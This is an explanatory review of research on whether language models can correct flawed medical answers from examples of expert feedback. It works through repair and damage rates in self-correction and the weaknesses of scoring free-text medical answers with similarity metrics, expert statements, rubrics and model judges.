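# Whether language models can correct their own flawed medical answers from a few examples of expert feedback

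## What is being asked, and how to count a correction

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and millions of people ask them medical questions. Some of the answers are wrong or leave out something the patient needs, and a clinician can usually write down what is wrong with them. Researchers would like to reuse these comments. If a model is given a few flawed answers with experts' criticisms, can it correct a different flawed answer, and how often does it make a sound one worse?

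In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) had physicians grade 888 chatbot answers to 222 questions of the kind people type into a search engine. One question was what to do about a constipated child. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT at the time, suggested water or a little diluted fruit juice. The physician commented that infants under six months should have no water, and the worst outcome the study lists for this advice is the infant's death. The study collected criticisms but no corrected answers. A corrected answer here would still suggest water for older children, but say that a baby under six months should have none and send the parents of a young baby to a paediatrician.

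That answer contained a harmful statement, but others fail by leaving something out. When asked about a suicidal child, Meta's Llama told the parent to ask the child directly about any plan, but never said to go to the emergency department if the child has one. The physicians found problems in 21.6% of Claude's answers and 43.2% of Llama's, and they marked 18% to 22% of each chatbot's answers as missing important information. The kinds of mistake matter more here than the rates, which are old and somewhat rough because the answers date from late 2024 and a single physician graded each.

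A prompt is the text that a model receives before it writes. Few-shot prompting means putting a few worked cases into the prompt ahead of the real question. In a toy case from *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the prompt pairs "sea" with "la mer", "oysters" with "huitre" and "the window" with "la fenetre", then ends after "cheese". The model should supply "fromage", though the prompt never tells it to translate into French. Few-shot prompting does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) makes this part of its definition of the method. The examples therefore affect the model's answers only while they are in the prompt. Training a model on clinicians' corrections does change the weights, and Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023) class it separately in *Automatically Correcting Large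 Language Models*.

A worked case for correction usually consists of a question, a flawed answer, criticism of that answer and a corrected answer. Three situations are easy to confuse, and the example of the constipated child can illustrate them all.

- In self-review, the model gets its own answer back with an instruction to check it. It has no outside information at all.
- With feedback on other answers, the prompt also holds a few worked cases, say on fever, on heartburn and on breastfeeding after surgery. No expert has looked at the constipation answer.
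- With feedback on the answer at hand, a physician has read the constipation answer and objects to the water.

The question here concerns feedback on other answers, which few studies isolate. *Corrective In-Context Learning* (2025) tests a version of this outside medicine, with a model that sorts questions by type. The prompt shows earlier questions, each with the model's label and the correct one. For example, the model labelled a question about the name of the tallest mountain "entity", and the correct label was "location". The model must then give the correct label for a new question, which is shown with the label it first gave. In one such prompt, four of the eight examples are mistakes and four are labels the model got right. This mixture seems sensible, because a prompt containing only mistakes could suggest that every answer needs changing.

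Feedback on the answer being corrected is closer to ordinary editing. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors revised model-written replies to cataract patients, correcting errors such as fasting advice that was appropriate for general but not local anaesthesia. A model told about that error already has most of the solution, so fixing it is weak evidence that the model could have caught the error after reading about mistakes in other answers.

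### What a few examples can carry

Examples could plausibly teach a model which errors are typical (advice that ignores the patient's age, a missing warning about when to seek emergency care), how strict the experts are, and what form a corrected answer should take. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests an intuitive reason this might work. A model has learned much of the needed knowledge in training but has a vast range of possible outputs, and demonstrations help steer it towards the right ones. Some experimental support comes from *In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes* (2024), in which Zhang, Madaan and colleagues deliberately led models into mistakes on a few example questions, had them write general principles from those mistakes, and added the principles to the prompt for new questions. GPT-4 improved on ordinary few-shot prompting by 7.5% on DROP and 3.3% on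 HotpotQA, two question-answering tests, though no human expert wrote any of the principles.

It is less clear that models learn from the criticism itself. *No Need for Explanations* (2025) compared worked examples that explain the error with examples that show only the wrong and right answers, and concluded that models can do without the explanation. But it tested step-by-step reasoning problems, and in medicine the expert's comment may well contain a fact that a model could not infer by comparing the two answers.

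Examples cannot supply a medical fact that the model lacks and the prompt does not contain. *LittleLearner* (2026) demonstrates this limit on a small scale, using a model trained only on the knowledge of American elementary school. Without examples, the model solved 34% of mathematics problems at that level and 6% of those beyond it. Several styles of worked example changed how the model wrote, but none recovered performance beyond the elementary level, and most made results worse than giving no examples.

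An example can itself contain a useful fact. Draelos and colleagues found several chatbots recommending water for infants in answers to several different questions, so a physician's comment on the constipation answer would also help with an answer about a child's cough. It would not help answer a mother with herpes who asks about breastfeeding. This is the argument for matched examples, which a program picks because they resemble the new question.

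Some failures also occur because a model doesn't use knowledge it has, and examples have the best chance of correcting these. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) planted identical errors in the user's message and in the model's own reply. Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, the success rate for correcting errors was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap. However, these errors were artificial. When Tsui took mistakes that models had really made and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Missing knowledge may explain many of the mistakes they missed, though the experiment cannot show how many.

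### Finding, locating and fixing

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, divides correction into detecting that an answer is wrong, locating the error and correcting it. In the case of the constipated child, the model has to detect that the answer is wrong, identify the advice about water as the error without changing the rest, and then apply the correct age limit. An omission is harder to locate. No sentence in Llama's reply about the suicidal child is false, so the model would have to work out what a complete reply contains and identify what is missing.

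In experiments, models have struggled to find mistakes in reasoning but have corrected some of them once told where they were. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, took step-by-step solutions to logic and arithmetic puzzles, marked the first mistake in each, and asked five models to find it. GPT-4 did best, with an accuracy of 52.9%. The researchers then told Google's PaLM 2 where its mistakes were and had it redo each solution from that step. Depending on the puzzle, it corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, compared with 5% to 22% when they pointed it to a random step. These are old models, but *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models still struggle to find the faulty step, even when given a correct solution.

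Models can also fix an answer without recognising that it is wrong. In Li's experiment on school mathematics, Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong but repaired 29% when told to check its work, presumably because solving a problem afresh sometimes gives the right result. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% and repaired 27%. When the models received their own guesses about where the error lay, repairs fell to 13% and 16%. (Li writes that such hints hurt all three models, but the counts for the third, DeepSeek, show repairs rising from 5 to 8 out of 30.) A wrong hint can be worse than none, which is a worry for few-shot examples because a model that has seen three criticisms about infants might look for an infant problem in an answer about an adult.

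To correct an answer, a model has to notice that there is an error, locate it and fix it. An expert who comments on that answer points out the error and where it is, and often how to fix it. If the expert has commented only on other answers, the model must do all three steps itself, with a hint about what to look for.

### The four outcomes

A correction procedure in real use meets right answers as well as wrong ones, since nobody has sorted them beforehand. Each answer then ends up in one of four groups: right and still right, right and now wrong, wrong and now right, or wrong and still wrong. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted all four for self-review in a range of open models. For Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a test of 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages, the counts were these:

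| | Right after review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 2,762 | 159 |
| Wrong before | 122 | 227 |

The damage rate is the share of right answers that became wrong, which was 159 of 2,921 (5.4%). The repair rate is the share of wrong answers that became right, which was 122 of 349 (35%). The model was more than six times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to damage a right one, but its accuracy still fell from 89.3% to 88.2% because it started with far more right answers than wrong ones.

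The general rule follows from counting. Let A be the share of answers that are right at the start, d the damage rate and r the repair rate. Of the right answers, a share 1 − d survives, which contributes A(1 − d) to the final score. Of the wrong answers, which make up 1 − A of the total, a share r gets repaired, which contributes (1 − A)r. So

new accuracy = A(1 − d) + (1 − A)r

Subtracting A leaves a change of (1 − A)r − Ad. Correction pays only if this is positive, which means that d has to stay below r(1 − A)/A. Suppose that a procedure repairs 40% of the wrong answers, and run it on 1,000 answers:

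| Starting accuracy | Wrong answers | Repaired at r = 40% | Damage rate at which the gain vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 160 | 26.7% |
| 80% | 200 | 80 | 10.0% |
| 90% | 100 | 40 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 50 | 20 | 2.1% |

A procedure that fixes 40% of wrong answers but damages 10% of right ones would raise a model's accuracy from 60% to 70%, but would lower a more accurate model's from 90% to 85%. Tyen and colleagues make the same point with rates they measured on one of their puzzles. Those rates would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% and lower an accuracy of 99% to 92.8%.

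In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show that if a model corrects a constant share r of its wrong answers and spoils a constant share d of its right ones in each round, its accuracy settles at r/(r + d), whatever its starting accuracy. If r is 40% and d is 10%, accuracy settles at 80%, so a model that starts above 80% gets worse with repeated correction. Their predicted curves closely matched the results of five rounds of self-review across eight models.

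The formula counts repairing a wrong answer and damaging a correct one equally, but in medicine the harm may matter more than the repair. Zhang allows for a weight on harm but tests only a weight of one. If a new error counts three times as much as a repair, the limit at 90% accuracy drops from 4.4% to about 1.5%. The formula also assumes that someone can judge whether an answer is right. For a page of medical advice, that means comparing it with a reference answer that experts wrote or approved.

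### Better models, and what researchers have found since 2023

The more accurate the model, the lower the damage rate it can tolerate before correction does more harm than good. The repair rate may fall too, if a strong model's remaining errors are harder to correct. In Li's experiment, the most accurate model, DeepSeek at 94%, repaired 5 of its 30 errors (16.7%), while the two weaker models repaired 27% and 29% of theirs. Thirty errors are too few for a reliable estimate, but a repair rate of 16.7% would put DeepSeek's tolerable damage rate near 1%.

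Strong models can also be more careful with answers they already have right. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Pro review its own answers to a set of hard reasoning problems. It corrected only about 9% of its wrong answers but changed only about 0.5% of its right answers to wrong ones, and accuracy rose from 80.9% to 82.3%. On expert-level multiple-choice questions, the older Gemini 2.5 Pro overturned 27% of the answers it had got right, but accuracy alone would not have revealed this because it still rose by about one point.

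The damage rate also depends on how the request is worded. Zhang gave 11 models five review instructions on BoolQ. Average accuracy fell under all five, though it fell least with a neutral request to double-check. The more forceful invitations to change the answer added more damage than repair. A prompt full of expert criticisms could easily act as such an invitation.

Early enthusiasm for self-correction rested partly on experiments in which revision could not make a right answer wrong. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out that several earlier studies had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. Right answers were therefore never revised, which sets d to zero, so accuracy could only rise. Without that help, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-review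 and to 89.0% after two. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the field and found no convincing success on general tasks when the feedback came from the model itself, though models revised well when they had reliable outside feedback.

Both works also object that any information that helps the model revise might have helped it answer well the first time, and this applies directly to few-shot correction. On one sentence-writing task, earlier researchers had reported that self-correction raised the score from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues wrote a clearer initial prompt, and the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt. Self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%. A fair test of expert criticisms as examples would therefore also show them to the model before its first answer.

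Findings since then have been more mixed than the 2023 verdict. Zhang found that self-review lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, but in only 10 of 28 on school mathematics. Stav and colleagues pooled five models and found gains on every test they tried. The largest gain was on logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, where self-review removed about two thirds of the errors. A question about a constipated child has no such easy check, because whether water is safe depends on the child's age, which the parent has not mentioned, and on a fact about infants that is not in the question.

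## How a corrected answer is scored against a reference

Calculating repair and damage rates requires scoring every answer before and after correction. A program can score multiple-choice answers, but scoring free-text advice, such as a page about a constipated child, takes something closer to judgement. Researchers have found several substitutes for having a physician read every answer, but all of them miss some mistakes, including kinds that a correction is supposed to fix.

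### Matching a multiple-choice key

A multiple-choice exam question comes with an answer key, so an answer is correct if its letter matches the key. This method is simple and leaves little room for dispute, but the printed options help the model. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave 14 models 3,076 medical questions with the options and then, for three of the four question sets, without them. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and the two models built for medicine lost the most. Another model graded the free-text answers, so its strictness may explain part of the fall. Memory of published questions seems to matter less than the options. The strongest models could reconstruct about one question in four from its options alone, but accuracy held up on the questions that models could not reconstruct.

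Multiple-choice questions make correction look easier than it is. If a model is told that its answer to a four-option question is wrong and picks at random from the other three, it will correct a third of its errors on average. Real medical questions, such as a parent's message to a clinic about a baby, don't come with answer options. Checking whether the model chose the right letter also can't show whether a written answer would have left out a warning.

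### Text similarity

When the correction is written text, a program can measure how closely it resembles the reference. ROUGE-1 counts the individual words that the two texts share. Precision is the number of shared words divided by the length of the correction, and recall is the same number divided by the length of the reference. The usual score is the harmonic mean of the two, which equals twice the number of shared words divided by the combined length of both texts.

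Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting*, quote a sentence from MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts, about half of which contain a planted error: "Patient is diagnosed with aortic stenosis after physical examination reveals a double apical impulse." The reference correction replaces "aortic stenosis" with "hypertrophic cardiomyopathy" and leaves the other 12 words alone. Here is how ROUGE-1 would score four possible responses:

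| Response | Length | Words shared with the reference | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence left as it was | 14 | 12 | 0.86 |
| Diagnosis changed to "aortic regurgitation" (also wrong) | 14 | 12 | 0.86 |
| "The double apical impulse points to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy." | 8 | 5 | 0.45 |
| Reference wording | 14 | 14 | 1.00 |

A correct diagnosis worded differently from the reference scores about half as much as the original answer with its error left in. ROUGE-1 mostly rewards copying here, because only two of the 14 words are wrong.

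Two other measures are designed to compare meaning. BERTScore converts each word into a list of numbers that depends on its context, then pairs it with the closest word in the other text. BLEURT is a neural network that researchers trained on human ratings to predict how well one text conveys the meaning of another. Both should penalize the reworded correction less. But they will probably still rate two sentences as similar when only the heart diagnosis differs, even though the two diagnoses may need very different treatment.

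Ahmed and colleagues average all three measures, citing earlier work in which the measures tracked expert judgement of clinical corrections well. They compute the average only where both the reference and the model supply a correction, so an error that the model missed doesn't lower the score. A needless change to a correct note doesn't lower it either, so the average doesn't include a damage rate.

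Doctors' scores show how much depends on wording. Two physicians corrected MEDEC notes, and their corrections scored 0.45 and 0.71 on average. The lower-scoring physician was better at telling whether a note contained an error (79.6% against 71.6%) and about as good at finding the sentence that contained it. Ahmed and colleagues also report an average of 0.69 for o1-mini, a small OpenAI model. o1-mini may correct notes far better than the lower-scoring physician, but that physician may simply have worded the corrections differently.

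### Checking expert-written statements one by one

A better approach is to break the reference into separate facts. *K-QA* (Manes, Ronn and colleagues, 2024) started from 1,212 questions patients asked on a medical chat service. Physicians wrote answers to 201 of them, and a panel split these answers into 1,589 short statements. The panel marked 892 as "Must Have", meaning that a patient needs to hear them, and the other 697 as "Nice to Have". The work took about 450 hours and cost around $30,000, which helps explain why such references are rare.

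For each statement, a checker decides whether the model's answer conveys it, contradicts it or does neither. Two scores follow:

comprehensiveness = Must Have statements conveyed ÷ all Must Have statements

hallucination rate = number of statements, of either type, that the answer contradicts

The hallucination rate is the number of physicians' statements that an answer contradicts, not a proportion. In one K-QA example, the model answered that Buspar, a drug for anxiety, and Zoloft, an antidepressant, had no known major interactions. The physicians wrote that combining them may raise the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction. The answer contradicted one statement and conveyed none of the essential ones, so its hallucination rate is 1 and its comprehensiveness is 0.

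This method suits corrections well because it counts omissions and can detect damage inside an answer that has improved overall, which a single verdict of right or wrong on the whole answer would not show. Suppose the reference for the constipated child has four essential statements. The original answer conveys two of them and contradicts the one about water for young infants. A revised answer fixes the water advice but drops the essential statement about when to see a doctor. The hallucination rate falls from 1 to 0 while comprehensiveness stays at 50%, and comparing the two answers statement by statement shows one repair and one new omission.

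False claims about anything the reference doesn't cover have no effect on either score. If the revised answer recommends a laxative at ten times the proper dose and no reference statement mentions laxatives, both scores stay the same. An empty answer has a perfect hallucination rate, though its comprehensiveness is zero. Longer answers also have more chances to include what the physicians wanted. When Manes and colleagues gave GPT-4 a prompt with three worked examples, comprehensiveness rose from 57.5% to 67.7%, but the average answer grew from 63 words to 133. Contradictions went from about 24 to 25 per 100 answers. GPT-4 was writing first answers rather than corrections, but the results suggest that examples may help more with omissions than with false statements.

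K-QA uses a language model, GPT-4, as its checker. On a test set of 402 statements, any two of three physicians gave the same label 83.2% of the time, and GPT-4 matched the physicians' majority 83.0% of the time. GPT-4 therefore did about as well as a physician might, though it disagreed with the majority on about one label in six.

### Physician-written rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for one question, each worth a set number of points. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, 262 physicians wrote criteria worth from −10 to 10 points, so they can reward good advice and penalise dangerous recommendations that they foresee. A model checks the answer against each criterion separately, adds up the points for the criteria it meets, and divides by the sum of all the positive point values.

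In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how rubric scoring deals with mistakes that nobody foresaw. They had o3, an OpenAI model, answer questions from HealthBench and two similar tests. They listed 13 types of medical error, and another model inserted one error at a time into the answers while changing little else. A program checked the size of each edit, and a further model checked that the error was present and could matter to the patient. The usual grader then scored the original and altered versions of each answer with the same rubric.

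| Test | Pairs | Original scored higher | Same score | Version with the error scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

The rubrics usually gave both versions the same score. HealthBench Professional did worst, probably in part because its rubrics average about two criteria per question, compared with eleven in HealthBench. On HealthBench, the original scored higher in a majority of pairs for only three types of error: telling a patient who needs care to wait (72.8%), recommending the wrong treatment (60.5%) and missing a reason not to give a drug (56.7%). It scored higher in 33.6% of pairs for omissions, 19.9% for wrong doses and 15.8% for wrong numerical thresholds.

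Twelve clinicians and medical students reviewed 117 of the HealthBench pairs. In 80.3% of their reviews, they said the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. They said this in every review of a dose or threshold error, and these are among the errors that the rubrics handled worst.

The experiment also applies in reverse to corrections. If a model found one of these wrong doses and restored the original, its rubric score would rise only about 20% of the time. If it introduced the wrong dose while "correcting" a sound answer, its score would fall equally rarely. Rubric scores therefore underestimate how often a model fixes such errors and how often it introduces them. Undetected new errors are the bigger concern for an accurate model, which can tolerate very few of them. The errors in the experiment were artificial, and nobody had verified that the original answers contained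 no others, so the exact percentages may not apply to natural mistakes.

A rubric's author can list what a good answer should contain, but not every number an answer might get wrong. Specific criteria still help. In a separate experiment with 490 pairs of right and wrong answers, Farrow and colleagues measured how often a detailed rubric ranked the right answer higher, counting ties as half. On the hardest cases the result was 0.792, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and it fell to 0.662 when they removed the criteria that checked specific facts.

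They also tried searching the web for evidence on each claim. This flagged the planted error in about 78% of 380 HealthBench pairs that the rubrics had tied, but it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those claims may have been real mistakes, but with so many original answers flagged, the method will be hard to use for measuring damage.

### A model judge, and how to adjust for its errors

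The simplest way to score free text is to show a model the answer and the reference and ask whether they match. *Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o for this. The study tests whether a model answers questions about hospital records better after seeing another model's past mistakes. Unusually, it also measures how often GPT-4o's judgments are wrong.

Three medical students labelled 100 answers from BioMistral, a small medical model, and their majority vote served as the truth. The results were as follows:

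| | GPT-4o accepted | GPT-4o rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, according to the students | 83 | 4 | 87 |
| Wrong, according to the students | 2 | 11 | 13 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

GPT-4o agreed with the majority on 94 answers, but a judge that accepted everything would have agreed on 87. Two rates are more informative than the agreement count. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, here 83/87, or 0.954. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here 2/13, or 0.154.

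With these two rates one can estimate the true accuracy p from the observed accuracy. The judge accepts a share TPR of the right answers and a share FPR of the wrong ones, so

observed = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

and solving for p gives

p = (observed − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. GPT-4o accepted 89.1% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers before any correction, so the formula gives an estimate of (0.891 − 0.154)/(0.954 − 0.154), or 92.1%. It raises observed scores above 77% and lowers those below.

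The formula has a side effect on gains. When one adjusted score is subtracted from another, the FPR in the numerator cancels, leaving the observed gain divided by TPR − FPR. Here that means dividing by 0.80, which enlarges every gain by a quarter: four points become five. Losses grow by a quarter too, and so does the statistical uncertainty, so an adjusted gain is no better supported than the raw one. (In Med-HEAL the adjusted scores before correction follow from the formula, but the printed scores after correction do not.)

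The estimate that the adjustment enlarges gains by a quarter is uncertain, because the FPR is based on only 13 wrong answers. A standard 95% interval for 2 out of 13 runs from about 2% to 45%. The adjustment would enlarge gains by 7% at the low end of that interval and double them at the high end.

In the text version of the paper's audit table, the cell for wrong answers that GPT-4o rejected reads 2, but it should read 11 to match the row total of 13, the column total of 15, the agreement of 94% and the paper's own calculation of the FPR. The 2 is almost certainly a printing or conversion error, and it doesn't affect the reported agreement or FPR.

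The paper describes a random sample of 100 answers, of which GPT-4o had accepted 63 and rejected 37, in line with its 63.8% acceptance rate over all 962 questions. But in the table, GPT-4o accepts 85 and the students accept 87. A random sample would hardly ever differ that much from the full set. Perhaps the judge's instructions changed between the two counts, or the table covers a different sample. Either way, the audit has far fewer wrong answers than its description suggests, and it isn't clear that its error rates apply to the full set.

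Liao and colleagues also apply the rates from BioMistral's answers to four other models, and to answers before and after correction. This could matter a good deal. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are wrong and correction only makes them more convincing, so that the judge accepts 25% of the wrong answers instead of 15%. Observed accuracy would rise by two points even though no answers had been fixed.

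Judges' errors distort repair and damage rates even more than they distort accuracy. Suppose a procedure rewords 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, without changing any facts. Before the rewording, a judge with GPT-4o's error rates would reject about 41 right answers and 85 wrong ones. If its errors on the reworded versions were independent of those on the originals, it would then accept about 39 of the 41 and 13 of the 85. The apparent repair rate would be about 40%, and the apparent damage rate about 6%. In practice, a judge probably repeats many of its errors when the wording changes only a little, so the distortion should be smaller. But a study that reports these rates from single verdicts should check for it by rewording the answers, changing nothing else, and counting the apparent repairs.

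### How far clinicians agree

The audit compared GPT-4o with the majority vote of three students, who often disagreed. Individually, they matched the majority on 89, 87 and 80 of the 100 answers. With only two options, at most one student could dissent on each answer, so these figures imply that all three agreed on only 56. The strictest was a first-year student who had not yet worked with patients.

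Experienced clinicians also disagree, and how much depends on what they are judging. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) hired six physicians to rate 300 answers to K-QA questions, with some answers written by K-QA's physicians and others by models. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The table compares their results with those from the other studies.

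| What the raters judged | Source | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a clinical note contains an error | Ahmed and colleagues | 69.0% |
| Which sentence contains the error | Ahmed and colleagues | 57.9% |
| Whether an answer conveys or contradicts a statement | Manes and colleagues | 83.2% (kappa 0.70) |
| Whether a planted error could change diagnosis or management | Farrow and colleagues | 69.2% |
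| Whether an answer is medically correct | Bologna and colleagues | kappa 0.74 for whole answers, about 0.9 by sentence |
| Whether an answer states the risks | Bologna and colleagues | kappa 0.24 for whole answers, 0.27 to 0.43 by sentence |

Raw percentages can overstate how well raters agree. In the study of planted errors, reviewers answered "yes" about four times in five, and two people answering at random in that proportion would agree 68% of the time, nearly as often as the clinicians did. Much of the disagreement came from a few types of error. Both reviewers objected when an answer about a child's ear infection recommended aspirin, which can cause a rare and dangerous illness in children. They disagreed about an invented citation attached to a correct statistic about hair transplants. A doctor thought the citation might sway the patient's decision, while a physiotherapist thought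 it was unethical but irrelevant to treatment.

Physicians agree with each other most when they check whether a given sentence is true. They agree much less about what an answer should have mentioned, since each has to imagine the complete answer first. This makes omissions the hardest errors to score. GPT-4o showed the same pattern when Bologna and colleagues used it as a judge. It agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other on correctness and relevance, but less well on risks.

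### When the reference is at fault

All these methods assume the reference is right and reasonably complete. The physicians who wrote K-QA's answers had unlimited time, and a colleague reviewed their work. But when Bologna and colleagues' raters scored those answers for stating risks, the average was 0.03 out of 1 when they rated whole answers and 0.29 when they rated individual sentences. The raters agreed poorly on this point, so the figures are rough, and models didn't score well either. Still, many of these references seem to lack warnings that another physician would want. A correction that adds such a warning, even a sound one, gains nothing in comprehensiveness, and the extra words lower its ROUGE-1 score.

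Medical questions also often have more than one good answer. For high blood pressure in a patient with diabetes, K-QA's physicians would accept either ACE inhibitors or ARBs, two families of drugs, but not both together. If the reference named only ACE inhibitors, a model that changed its answer from ARBs to ACE inhibitors would seem to have corrected an error. The K-QA panel avoided this by writing a single essential statement that allowed either family, with optional statements about adding other drugs. This approach works as long as the people writing the reference think of the alternatives beforehand.

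A reference can go out of date when guidelines change, and a correction that follows the new guideline is then scored as making the answer worse. A grading model's knowledge can also go out of date. When Farrow and colleagues added a criterion against fabricated evidence to their rubrics, the grader often flagged real studies as fabricated, especially those published after its training data ended. One way to find reference answers that may be wrong is to look for questions where models agree with each other but not with the reference. Nananukul and Kejriwal identified the exam questions that all twelve of their main models missed and on which at least eight gave the same answer. Such agreement may mean that the models share a mistake or that the reference is wrong, so a person has to check each question.

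A spelling mistake in a reference can distract a judge. One Med-HEAL question asks what caused a patient's thigh-bone fracture and how surgeons treated it. The reference gives the cause as a drug called "phosphomax", apparently a misspelling of the osteoporosis drug Fosamax, and the treatment as a hip replacement. BioMistral's answer attributed the fracture to a fall and described an operation to insert a metal nail. GPT-4o correctly rejected the answer, but its explanation corrected the drug's name and discussed which kind of nail surgeons normally use, without mentioning the hip replacement. It seems to have relied on general medical knowledge instead of comparing the two texts. A judge that works this way could accept an answer that describes the usual treatment for a fracture but not the one this patient received.

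## Review without expert help: GPT-4o on medical exam questions

Exam questions with an answer key avoid most of the scoring problems of free text, so they are convenient for measuring how well a model corrects its medical answers without help. Expert feedback has to beat that result to be worth the clinicians' time. Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026) measured unaided correction in two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, in *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*

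The evaluation used three tests. MedQA has 1,273 questions from US medical licensing exams, HeadQA has 244 from Spanish exams for medical specialists, and PubMedQA has 500 about research findings, based on paper abstracts.

The first prompt tells the model that it is a board-certified physician and asks it to think step by step before choosing an answer. The second tells it that it is a "critical medical reasoning reviewer", shows it the question with its own answer and reasoning, and asks it to look for factual errors and logical flaws. If the model replies that it is satisfied, the process ends. Otherwise it writes new reasoning and a new answer, which go through the same review, for up to ten rounds. For questions where the model never replied that it was satisfied, the researchers also computed a majority vote over all its answers. Neither prompt contains worked examples, and nothing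 tells the model whether its answer was right.

The last column below converts the percentages into questions.

| Test | Model | Before review | After review | Right answers gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | GPT-4o | 87.80% | 88.80% | about +13 |
| MedQA | GPT-4o-mini | 74.80% | 76.00% | about +15 |
| HeadQA | GPT-4o | 91.39% | 90.57% | −2 |
| HeadQA | GPT-4o-mini | 79.10% | 79.10% | 0 |
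| PubMedQA | GPT-4o | 70.80% | 69.00% | −9 |
| PubMedQA | GPT-4o-mini | 71.60% | 69.60% | −10 |

GPT-4o's drop on HeadQA amounts to two questions, though it looks nearly as large as its gain on MedQA. Over all 2,017 questions, GPT-4o finished with about two more right answers than it started with, and GPT-4o-mini with about five more. Further rounds of review didn't produce a meaningful gain either. Accuracy usually settled after a few reviews, and GPT-4o-mini's score on MedQA fluctuated.

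The fall on PubMedQA is a little surprising because GPT-4o got 146 of those questions wrong at first. By the accuracy formula, a model with many wrong answers to fix can turn more correct answers wrong before its accuracy falls. Zhan and colleagues suggest that exam cases involve chains of assumptions that the model can catch on review, whereas errors on PubMedQA come from misreading the evidence, which it may misread again. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

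### What a net figure hides

A gain of 13 questions could mean that review corrected 13 wrong answers and changed no right ones to wrong, or that it corrected 60 and changed 47 right ones to wrong. These are very different results for a patient. They also differ as evidence, because 13 changes in the same direction would hardly ever happen by chance, while a split at least as uneven as 60 to 47 would happen about one time in four. Zhan and colleagues set out to study whether review fixes errors or introduces them, but they do not report separate counts.

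They do report how often GPT-4o accepted its first answer without revising it, which limits what the missing numbers could be. The rate was above 85% on each test, so the model revised at most 74 answers on PubMedQA. Since 146 of its first answers there were wrong, at least 72 wrong answers, about half, passed the first review. Revision changed nine more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, so GPT-4o corrected at most 32 answers, or 22% of those it first got wrong.

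The same reasoning gives much less precise estimates for MedQA. GPT-4o may have corrected anywhere from 13 to about 101 of its 155 wrong answers, and changed anywhere from none to about 88 of its 1,118 right answers to wrong ones.

Other studies suggest that a lot of cancelling is normal. Siam, Varela and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking large language models on the United States medical licensing examination*, asked four models "Are you sure?" after each of 376 sample exam questions. The models were GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen2.5-Max. Between them they changed 92 answers, but no model's score moved by more than two questions. GPT-4o-mini changed 22 answers and ended two down, so it could have made as many as ten repairs and twelve new errors. (Some of the 22 changes may have swapped one wrong answer for another.)

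In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, self-review improved 233 answers and worsened 342 across five models that don't reason at length before answering. In about 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the main cause was that the model found a fault that wasn't there. Self-review did the most harm on easy questions, presumably because the models had answered more of them correctly to begin with.

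### Two studies from 2023

Early medical studies of self-correction reported much better results, but they tested it only on bad answers. For *Benchmarking large language models’ performances for myopia care* (2023), Lim, Pushpanathan and colleagues asked ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard 31 common questions about short-sightedness. Three paediatric ophthalmologists graded each answer poor, borderline or good. Whenever the overall rating was poor, the researchers replied, "That does not seem quite right. Could you kindly review?" A week later, the same doctors graded the revised answers without knowing they were revisions.

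Ratings improved for 3 of 5 poor answers from ChatGPT-3.5, 2 of 3 from ChatGPT-4 and 3 of 5 from Bard. (The abstract gives 2 of 5 for ChatGPT-3.5, but the text and the score table both give 3.) One answer per chatbot went all the way from poor to good. Lim and colleagues call this a substantial ability to self-correct.

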